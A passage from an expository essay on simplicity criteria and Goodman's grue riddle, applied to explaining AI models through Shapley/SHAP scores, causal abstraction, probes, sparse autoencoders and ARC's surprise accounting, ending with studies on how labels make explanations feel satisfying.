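- We can go on measuring ordinary positions. The theory then has to include formulas that relate ξ to the position at each later time, and these get longer with every bounce.
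- We can treat ξ as something we measure directly. This works at the start, when ξ is just the ball's position and momentum. But after a few bounces, balls that started within a millimetre of each other have scattered across the table. If we find a ball in a particular one-millimetre range, it could have come from many separate, very small ranges of starting points. Its error range in terms of ξ is therefore in many pieces.

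Scorzato concludes that ξ is not directly measurable at later times, and that a theory that used it would need new basic measurements for almost every observation. The example shows that the most natural way of making this theory trivially short fails, but not that every other way would. Scorzato accepts this, and argues that anyone who says a trivial version exists should produce it. The argument also needs a theory with rich consequences. Scorzato allows that someone might compress Ptolemy's model of a few planets into a very short theory with measurable terms, because the planets' motions repeat.

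The 2012 paper did not apply this reasoning to grue. It called both green and grue "perfectly measurable" and accepted that the requirement did not rule out the grue law. The split-box argument came later. In the 2025 draft, Scorzato argues that green and grue differ because measuring grue requires something in addition to a colour-measuring instrument.

A sceptic can raise the same riddle about the instrument. Up to 2029, it has given the same reading for stones that were all both green and grue, so when we say that it detects green, we are predicting that it will still respond to green in 2031. Scorzato would not claim to have proved this. On Scorzato's view, a theory's assumptions include what we can measure, and we test them all together. Scorzato aims to identify the rule scientists follow when they reject theories like the grue law, not to show that the rule will succeed. This is a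 fair answer to Goodman's question, which was about the difference between the two laws, but it does not show that the green law is more likely to be true.

### Counting patterns instead of words

Like refined MDL, learning theory measures how many different patterns a whole set of hypotheses can fit. Learning theorists call this the set's capacity. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) argues that capacity is a sound notion of simplicity for sets, and that no comparable notion exists for single hypotheses.

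The best-known measure of capacity is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. It applies to hypotheses that label each case yes or no. A set of hypotheses shatters a group of cases if, for every possible combination of labels, some hypothesis in the set gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set shatters.

Suppose each case is the date on which someone first examines an emerald, and the question is whether the emerald is green. Different sets of hypotheses then have different VC dimensions:

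| Set of hypotheses | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| The green law alone | 0 |
| The grue law alone | 0 |
| Green until some date and blue from then on, for every possible date | 1 |
| Any number of switches between green and blue, at any dates | Infinite |

For any single date, the third set has one hypothesis that makes the emerald green and another that makes it blue. It cannot shatter two dates, because no hypothesis in it makes the earlier emerald blue and the later one green. The fourth set can produce any combination of colors for any number of dates.

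Renaming the hypotheses changes none of these numbers. Using fewer parameters doesn't necessarily lower the VC dimension either. Sterkenburg's example is a family of waves with a single parameter, a, where the answer at x is yes if sin(ax) is positive. This family has infinite VC dimension. For example, if we want the answers no, yes, no at the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, we can set a to 1,011 times π. The tens digit, 1, gives "no" at 0.1; the hundreds digit, 0, gives "yes" at 0.01; and the thousands digit, 1, gives "no" at 0.001. Other digits give the other combinations, and longer numbers do the same for more points, so the single parameter can store as many answers as we like.

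We can still change the VC dimension by redescribing the cases. The philosopher Daniel Steel considered treating every pair of observations as one, which lowers the VC dimension. In a second paper, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) replies that this also makes the sample smaller, so the relation between the VC dimension and the amount of data needed stays the same.

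The argument for simplicity is based on that relation. With enough data, every hypothesis in a set with a finite VC dimension will probably do about as well on new cases as on the sample. No amount of data guarantees this if the VC dimension is infinite. The data needed grow with the VC dimension, and halving the allowed gap between the error rates on the sample and on new cases takes about four times as much data. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument, because people who want the guarantee have to keep their set of hypotheses simple, whether or not the world is simple.

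The guarantee is that we will find nearly the best hypothesis in the set, which may still be a bad one. Someone who considers only "all emeralds are red" has this guarantee, even though the hypothesis has been wrong about every emerald so far and will probably be wrong about nearly all the others. Sterkenburg agrees that we cannot use the theory to work out which set contains a good hypothesis, and that we have to rely on what we already know about the subject. Muhlstein is more sceptical, because a smaller set gives more confidence about what it contains by excluding everything else, and outside mathematics we can rarely be sure that the truth has not been excluded.

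Sterkenburg's second paper relaxes the demand for one simple set. A learner can start with a very rich set, such as all polynomials, and arrange it as a list of simpler sets, such as lines, then quadratics, then cubics. The learner then chooses the hypothesis that best balances fit against a penalty for the capacity of its set. Again, the theory does not determine which list to use, and, as with codes, the learner has to fix the list before seeing the data.

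The philosopher John Norton argues that such a list helps only if it matches the facts of the subject, so appeals to simplicity just stand in for background knowledge. Sterkenburg replies that some guarantees hold wherever in the list the truth lies, and that a learner who just takes the best fit from a very rich set loses those guarantees. Using some list is therefore a good strategy even if the truth is complicated. But Norton is right that how quickly a particular list leads to the truth depends on the subject.

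Like NML, capacity does not favor either green or grue, since each law on its own has a VC dimension of 0. The guarantee also assumes that old and new cases are drawn from the same source in the same way. Every emerald in our sample is dated before 2030, so the guarantee does not cover emeralds from 2031.

### The least specific hypothesis

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing hypotheses by weakness instead of length. A hypothesis is weak if it is compatible with many cases. "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, because it rules out almost everything. Bennett's rule is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

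The definition starts from a finite vocabulary of basic facts. A statement is a set of these facts that can be true together, and its length is the number of facts in it. Its weakness is the number of statements in the language that include it. In one of Bennett's examples, the language has six statements, and two hypotheses fit the data. One is a single fact that appears in two of the six statements. The other is a pair of facts that appear together in four of them, so it is weaker even though it is longer. Bennett proves that if all possible tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits gives the best chance of being right about new cases.

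Bennett tested this on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, so there were 16 correct strings for addition and 16 for multiplication. Bennett gave a program some of these strings, and it found the weakest hypothesis that fit them and the shortest one. Each hypothesis was then used to fill in a missing bit in all 16 strings. The table shows how often each kind of hypothesis got every string right.

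| Task | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The difference for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error, but the weakest hypothesis clearly did better with 14 examples. However, the experiment measured length in only one vocabulary, made up of the eight bits and the words "not", "and" and "or". In a vocabulary with a term for carrying a digit, the correct rule for addition might have been short too. The results therefore show only that weakness beat length in the vocabulary tested.

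Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose an emerald is first examined in 2031. If the only colour words are GREEN and BLUE, the green law and the grue law each allow one description of it, GREEN and BLUE respectively, so they are equally weak. If we replace BLUE with NAVY and AZURE, the grue law allows two descriptions and becomes the weaker hypothesis. If we instead divide GREEN into two shades, the green law becomes the weaker one. We can therefore favour a hypothesis by dividing its cases more finely, though no longer by giving it a short name. Assuming that all tasks are equally likely does not favour either law, since it makes a world where later emeralds are blue as likely as one where they are green.

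Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, considers a vocabulary that contains every possible fact. Any behaviour can then be stated as a single fact, so all behaviours are equally simple, much as every system has a one-sentence axiom once Lewis's F is available. Bennett argues that weakness still distinguishes hypotheses even then, because it depends on what they allow and not on how we write them. People and machines can use only limited vocabularies, however, and Bennett suggests that natural selection favours those that give short forms to weak, widely useful rules. This would explain why short explanations so often work for us even though shortness itself has no effect. As with Quine's argument, selection can have favoured only vocabularies that worked in the past.

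### Green, grue and the two dials

Grue involves a sudden switch, but most relabelling in science is smooth, as with the two laboratories that made different predictions for the same lamp because their dials were numbered differently. The numbers on both dials rise steadily, so an unbroken range on one is also an unbroken range on the other. Convexity and measurability therefore don't favour either dial, and Scorzato's 2012 paper acknowledges that its requirement doesn't solve the curve-fitting problem.

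| Standard | Green or grue? | Which dial? | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Green, if that is the established term | The one in wider use | A record of past use |
| Natural properties | Green | The one that matches a real quantity | Knowledge of the real divisions |
| Convexity | Green | Neither | The dimensions of comparison |
| Measurability | Green | Neither | A list of what instruments measure directly |
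| Capacity | Neither | Neither | A set that contains a good hypothesis |
| Weakness | Depends on how finely the vocabulary divides colours | Neither | A vocabulary, and equally likely tasks |

Measurability is the most useful criterion for judging grue, because people can check what an instrument responds to more easily than which properties are natural. This criterion also doesn't depend on which words a community grew up with. Capacity is useful instead for deciding how many possibilities to consider with a given amount of data.

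The laboratories could try to choose between the dials by checking which one fits better with the rest of physics. Scorzato argues that a theory which shares its assumptions with others we already need is simpler overall, because we state those assumptions only once. Suppose the current through the lamp is proportional to the number on the first dial. The staff can then use the same quantity in their existing laws for batteries, wires and motors. With the second dial's numbers, their line for the lamp would still be straight, but each of those other laws would need a cube root. This is a reason to prefer the first dial, but only for people who already describe batteries, wires and motors in terms of current.

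## How the units of explanation change what is said about an AI model

The two laboratories disagreed about a lamp setting that nobody had tried. People who explain AI models have an advantage, because they can run a model on almost any input and read every number inside it. But they still have to choose the units of the explanation, such as which inputs count as separate features or which internal quantities count as steps of the computation. Different units can give different explanations of the same model.

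### Dividing credit among inputs

A common way to explain a model's decision about one person is to score each input feature by how much it contributed. Many of these scores are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for sharing revenue among partners. To calculate them, we reveal the features one at a time and note how much the model's output changes at each step. The change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. In symbols, the value of feature i is

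sum over all sets S of other features: [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the average output when we reveal only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i (n! is the number of ways to order n things).

Suppose a lender's model outputs 1, for "approve", if we have revealed that the applicant has both a steady job and a clean credit record, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who has both, revealing the job first leaves the output at 0, and then revealing the credit record raises it to 1. If we reveal the credit record first, the output rises only when we reveal the job. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 1/2.

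Now suppose the lender records credit history in two columns, "no missed payments" and "no defaults", and approval requires both. The output changes only when we reveal the last of the three features. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each scores 1/3. The job's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the lender approves the same people as before.

Recording the same fact differently can raise the job's score. If two credit agencies each report that the record is clean, and either report is enough, then revealing the job changes the output in four of the six orders, all except the two where the job comes first, so its score rises to 2/3.

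| How the lender records credit history | Score for the job | Total score for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two columns, both needed | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two columns, either one enough | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Adding up the credit columns' scores afterwards does not restore the original 1/2, because the formula has already treated each column as a separate partner. The number of partners in a business is usually clear, but the number of columns on a form is up to its designer. If credit history took up nine columns, all of them necessary, the job would score only 1/10.

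### Age in twelve ranges

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much the way features are represented affects explanations in practice. They used SHAP, the most widely used software for calculating Shapley values, to explain an XGBoost classifier, which combines many decision trees. The classifier used eight features, including age and race, from 2018 survey records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

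One test kept the classifier fixed and changed only how SHAP received a person's age. It divided ages into 12 equally wide ranges and replaced each exact age with the median age in its range. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth most important. Each set of scores still added up to the classifier's prediction.

Regrouping can have this effect because SHAP compares a person with the other people in the data. Hwang and colleagues give the example of Ann, a 30-year-old loan applicant. If most applicants are older, an age of 30 stands out and may get a high score, but "under 50" gets a low one because it describes most applicants.

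The largest shifts appeared when they also retrained the classifier on the regrouped ages. Age then moved by as much as 20 places for some people. There are more than eight places because SHAP scored each category of a feature such as race separately. Some of that movement may reflect real differences between the old and new classifiers, so this test is weaker evidence about explanations than the one with a fixed classifier.

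Merging racial categories had a similar effect on the explanation of a second classifier, which predicted whether people had public health insurance. Putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another reduced the importance of race to nearly zero, although the classifier had not changed. The importance scores still added up to the classifier's prediction for 98% of people.

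The arithmetic of SHAP is defensible, because these explanations arguably measure different things. "Green" and "grue" can each be defined in terms of the other without losing information, but nobody can recover an exact age from a range. If White and Black people are in the same category, the scores for race cannot reflect any difference in how the classifier treats the two groups. But a chart of the results labels the feature "age" or "race" either way, so a reader who sees only the chart cannot tell how the data were grouped. A firm could therefore hide its use of a protected feature by choosing a convenient grouping. Hwang and colleagues recommend that auditors examine both the model and how the firm prepared its data.

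### Matching a network to an algorithm

Feature scores leave out the steps between the input and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe those steps, ideally as an algorithm that a person could follow. They need a standard for deciding whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of the main candidates is causal abstraction, which requires that changing a step in the algorithm have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

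Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees a task with two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Two circles and two stars should get a "yes", and so should a circle with a square and a star with a moon. Two circles and a star with a moon should get a "no". The obvious algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then answers "yes" if P and Q are the same.

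Researchers can test whether a network works this way with an interchange intervention:

1. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to store P.
2. Run the network on a source input, such as a circle and a square with two stars. P is false here. Record the numbers in the chosen part.
3. Run the network on a base input, such as two circles with two stars. Partway through, replace the numbers in the chosen part with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.
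4. Make the same change in the algorithm. P becomes false and Q stays true, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no".
5. Check whether the network's answer is now "no" as well.

Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree.

The first step requires choosing units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network in which two neurons are enough to store P. The numbers x and y stand for the first two objects. One neuron computes x − y and the other computes y − x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The two neurons hold equal values exactly when the objects match.

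Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds s + t and another holds s − t, where s records whether the first pair matches and t records something else. Neither neuron alone stores s, but half their sum equals s. An alignment map is a function that translates the network's internal state into new variables like s and t. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change s, translate the result back into neuron values and let the network continue. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs, in which no group of neurons matched the algorithm. The algorithm did match after a rotation, a simple kind of linear map.

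An alignment map is a change of vocabulary, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated it can be.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
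- No layer may lose information about the input.
- Every layer must have some internal state that leads to each possible output.
- The network must be large enough, and its layers suitably arranged, to fit the algorithm's steps.
- The network must give the right answers.

They regard these conditions as reasonable in practice, though some networks fail the second or third. Under these conditions, an unrestricted map has a great deal of freedom. Because each internal state still identifies the input, the map can in effect calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated from that input, then translate any change to the algorithm into an internal state that produces the required output. The map contains the complexity, much as the meaning of Ξ contained the complexity of physics.

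Sutter and colleagues trained some maps, because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find one. They used Pythia, a family of language models available at many sizes and stages of training. The task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi are at a bar and Kristi gives something to somebody. The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm identifies the repeated name and then gives the other one.

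With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The map also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, neither of which could do the task. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so it doesn't cover these cases. They are evidence of a bigger problem than the theorem establishes, since a perfect score on this test does not show that a model uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

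More powerful maps can also change conclusions about where a network stores something. On the task with two pairs, non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in every layer of a small network, but linear maps matched it much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer keeps P and Q in a usable form by the third layer.

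### Keeping the map simple

The most obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and many researchers think that networks store most of their concepts linearly. But researchers who adopt this restriction assume part of what they want to find out. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though they knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model.

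Linear maps can also produce false explanations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose a language model correctly continues both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" with "is". An internal number n decides the verb. The model says "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive, and n is −1 for both phrases. Now add a neuron g that is −3 for the man and 3 for the woman, but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model does.

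A linear map can replace g and n with their sum, g + n, and their difference, g − n. For the man, the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For the woman, the sum is 2. If we put the woman's sum into the man's run and translate back, n becomes half of 2 − (−2), which is 2, and the verb becomes "are". The model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which it never does. The paper calls a variable like this sum a parasite feature, and reports finding such features in real language models with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

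Another remedy is to allow any map but penalize its complexity, as the definition cost penalizes new words. Some evidence suggests that this would work. Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through its training. The model began to master the task with names around step 3,000. A map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers matched it perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end. The map needed to find the algorithm therefore became simpler as the model learned the task.

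Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They found that linear maps followed the model's own performance most closely, which suggests that linear maps are the right ones here, but they cannot turn that intuition into an argument. Measuring a map's complexity also raises the original problem again, because their non-linear maps are neural networks, and the number of layers a network needs for a function depends on what each layer can do. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a test of whether a proposed abstraction is consistent with a system's behaviour, and acknowledges that a contrived map can pass if it is complex enough.

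A third check is to try the map on new cases. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which is good evidence that the map had partly memorized the names. Inventors of grue could choose a date far enough in the future that nobody could yet examine the decisive emeralds. But researchers can often write the decisive sentences themselves, although some situations may be hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

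### A match without an explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction. They define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps, and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because the map provides real control. Anyone who has it can change one step of the algorithm, leave the others alone, and correctly predict the result. But they argue that a true statement about implementation can be a poor explanation.

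One of their examples resembles green and grue. In the task with two pairs, the ordinary circuit works out whether the first pair matches (P) and whether the second pair matches (Q), then compares P and Q to get the final answer, R. A second circuit works out P and computes R directly from all four objects. It never computes Q, but Q can be defined from P and R, since the second pair matches exactly when P and R are the same. R can likewise be defined from P and Q. Changing P while leaving Q alone is a single change in the first circuit's vocabulary, but in the second circuit it means changing both P and R.

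Geiger and colleagues expect many people to feel that the second circuit does not really use the first one's algorithm. They think this is because people want explanations to help them predict what a system will do in new cases and after further training. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child works out P and Q. We would then expect the child to also solve it with arrows that point up or down. This prediction is justified if the parts we labelled P and Q belong to the child's own way of working, so that arrows affect them as faces did. A contrived map does not justify the prediction, because it was fitted to the old cases.

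Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables helped predict when language models would get new versions of a task right. One task was to decide whether a price lay between two numbers, and the new versions gave the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues conclude that different systems and tasks may need different classes of maps.

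Prediction is a better standard than a perfect score on familiar inputs, and it doesn't depend on what we call the variables. However, Geiger and colleagues somewhat overstate how hard the contrived maps are to find. They report that even multi-layered non-linear maps could not be learned. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, accuracy did stay around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object, but the non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate for the two algorithms that check whether objects match.

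### The length of a probe

Researchers faced the same trade-off earlier with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal state. If a simple probe succeeds, the network probably stores the property in an accessible form, but a powerful probe may succeed because it has learned to compute the property itself.

In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed judging probes by minimum description length. Suppose we want to send somebody the labels "noun" or "not a noun" for 1,000 words, and the receiver already has the network's internal states. Sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits. A simple probe might take 50 bits to describe and need 300 bits of corrections, for a total of 350. A powerful probe might need no corrections but take 900 bits to describe. The simple probe gives the shorter message even though it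 makes mistakes.

Minimum description length (MDL) measures accuracy and complexity in the same unit, bits. The study of alignment maps still lacks a common unit for the two. But the number of bits needed to describe a probe depends on the code used for probes. Sutter and colleagues list MDL probes among several proposed solutions and say the debate about probes was never resolved.

### Dictionaries for activations

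A probe tests for a concept that the researcher has already chosen, while a sparse autoencoder is meant to find concepts without the researcher specifying them first. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each internal state of a language model as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. They have found features that respond to specific subjects, such as a particular chemical element.

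Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an explanation as a two-part code. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once and then, for each token (a word or part of a word), transmits which features are active and how strongly. If k of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, a token takes about k × (B + log2 D) bits.

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, a small language model, k is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 internal numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, which reproduces only 93% of the variation in those numbers. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed to define the dictionary, about 154 million for 25,000 features of 768 numbers each at 8 bits a number. The savings per token would add up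 to that after about 39,000 tokens, which is a small amount of text for a language model.

Researchers usually train autoencoders to use as few features at a time as possible, which is a different goal from making the whole message short. Suppose a tenth of a set of pictures contain something blue and a tenth contain something square. An autoencoder could have one feature for "blue" and one for "square". It could instead have three, for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue", so that no more than one is ever active. For each set of features, the table gives the average number active and the bits needed to record which are active, calculated with Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula.

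| Pictures that are both blue and square | Dictionary | Active features per picture | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1%, as expected by chance | Three features | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9%, so the two nearly always go together | Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 9%, so the two nearly always go together | Three features | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Counting active features always favours the larger dictionary, but counting bits favours it only if blue and square occur together clearly more often than chance (here, in more than about 2.5% of pictures). This is sensible, but it means the best units depend on which pictures we describe as well as on the model.

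Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared autoencoders that reproduced images of handwritten digits equally well. Those with small dictionaries learned points and fragments, and those with very large ones learned something close to whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest total description, and its features looked like pen strokes. In this case, a person might also choose pen strokes to describe the digits.

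But a short code may not be understandable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people be able to understand each feature without considering the others. Otherwise, a scheme could use fewer bits by making the meaning of every feature depend on all the rest.

### Is Einstein one feature or several?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its units can't be divided into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also studied two autoencoders for a newer model, Gemma 2.

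To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, the researchers added features to them from larger ones. Some nearly duplicated features the smaller dictionary already had, and adding them made its reconstructions worse. Others improved the reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

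To test whether features can be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had only 2,304 features and used about four at a time to rebuild each original feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

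The smaller features were not simply the true units either, since the second-level autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation among the original features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. For example, someone who wants to stop a model from talking about Einstein may want a single feature for him, while someone studying what the model associates with Einstein may want the parts.

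There is strong evidence that training ever-larger autoencoders would not produce a single dictionary of concepts. But dictionaries aren't all equally good, since some reconstruct the model's internal states much better than others. Researchers could use minimum description length (MDL) to choose a dictionary size, but the choice would depend on the texts, how much error they tolerate and which kinds of dictionary they consider.

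### Counting coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, scores explanations in a different way. Its method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how surprising a model's behaviour remains once we have the explanation, and adds the surprise of the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

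ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates as an example. The gates look random, but the output is true for all 256 combinations of the circuit's eight true-or-false inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 results is a one-bit surprise. A first explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that this gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit and makes each result less surprising. A complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, so one half is always true and the OR gate always outputs "true". To establish this, we must check 15 matches between the positions of NOT gates and seven between AND and OR gates.

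| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The last gate is an OR, and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| The bottom half is the opposite of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second and third explanations score almost the same, but the pattern of NOT gates is a step towards the complete explanation.

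Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length (MDL), but it keeps the circuit as it is and explains why this particular arrangement of gates always outputs true. An MDL explanation would be the shortest rule that gives the same outputs, which is "always output true".

It is also harder to cheat by inventing a word. We could call any circuit like this one "mirrored" and state the explanation in a few symbols, but the total would still be 23 bits. Those bits measure how unlikely the matches would be if someone had chosen the gates at random, and a new name doesn't change that. The total does change if we make a different assumption about how the circuit was chosen. If we assume that half of all circuits come from a factory that makes only mirrored ones, learning that a circuit is mirrored is about a one-bit surprise. This assumption has the same effect as the conjurors' codebook,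 which gave "90 heads" a one-bit codeword. For neural networks, ARC has an independent reason to choose one assumption over another, because training is a real process that selects some networks over others.

ARC considers a model fully understood when the explanation's total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the model. In the example, ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its opposite into the bottom half, so there was no further pattern to find.

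Applying the definition to trained networks has proved difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, the largest with 1,408 parameters. One with 10 parameters finds the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explains its accuracy in about 40 bits. The signs and rough sizes of the parameters take up 14 bits, comparisons between pairs of coefficients take up 4, and the other 22 are for two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers this plausibly a full understanding.

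The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC also studied a network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of this network's neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But ARC could not use these descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy well. If an explanation of why a model performs well must allow such an estimate, correctly labelling neurons is not enough.

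ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations of large networks. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network will fail. Nobody would need to translate the explanation into human concepts, but people would still have to specify what counts as a failure.

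## Why familiar labels make explanations convincing

ARC's explanations are for an algorithm to use, but most explanations have to convince a person. People judge an explanation by whether it sounds like an answer, not by counting bits, and a name can make it sound like one without adding information. In Molière's play *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), the examiners applaud a student doctor for saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep.

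### A tendency called Depathapy

*The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested whether names like this make explanations more satisfying. In the first experiment, each of 160 adults read one of four stories about someone behaving oddly. In one story, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Half of the participants read an explanation that only described a tendency, which in Randy's case was to imitate people and obey commands. The other half read that the person has "Depathapy", followed by the same description. The researchers invented this name and used it in all four stories, each loosely based on a different syndrome that few Americans have heard of.

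The named explanation is one word longer and adds no information about Randy, so it is slightly worse by description length. Yet participants found named explanations more satisfying, rating them 4.40 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.40 for unnamed ones. They also blamed the person less when the tendency had a name (4.55 compared with 5.40) and thought others with the tendency were more likely to behave the same way.

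Two more experiments, each with another 160 adults, changed the wording of both versions to find out what the name was contributing.

| Wording in both versions | With the name | Without the name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 | 1.00 |
| A condition defined by a tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 | 0.81 |
| A condition that causes a tendency | 4.08 | 3.74 | 0.34 (not significant) |

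Giffin and colleagues conclude that people take a name as a sign of an underlying cause, so the name adds little once the explanation mentions a cause outright. In the first two experiments, people who saw the name were also more inclined to think that the tendency had the same cause in everyone who had it. This belief statistically accounted for part of the name's effect.

The third experiment is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The paper reports that the name made significantly less difference there than in the second experiment, but this is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of almost 2 points and only 80 people read each version, so a drop in the name's measured effect from 0.81 to 0.34 points would not be unusual even if its true effect had stayed the same. Mentioning a cause was also supposed to improve the unnamed explanation, but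 its rating rose by only 0.16 points.

Aslanov and colleagues repeated the first experiment in Russian, in a paper also called *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022). Their 314 participants again found the named explanations more satisfying. But the name had no detectable effect on whether they believed in a common cause, which counts against Giffin and colleagues' account.

In a second experiment, 133 students read a story and answered the questions a week later. Those who had seen the name tended to forget it, but used words such as "disease" or "kleptomania" when they retold the story. They still blamed the person less and expected others to behave the same way. The name no longer had a significant effect on how satisfying they found the explanation, though an experiment this small could easily have missed one. Aslanov and colleagues suggest that people use a name to choose a familiar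 category, in this case illness, and then fill in what they know about illnesses. This fits the second experiment well, since the students still used the category after forgetting the name.

### Names that other people use

"Depathapy" was new to everyone, but most labels are already in use. Psychologists use Goodman's word "entrenchment" for how widely a community uses a label. In 2018, Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman reported that people think better of an explanation if its label is entrenched, even if the explanation tells them little.

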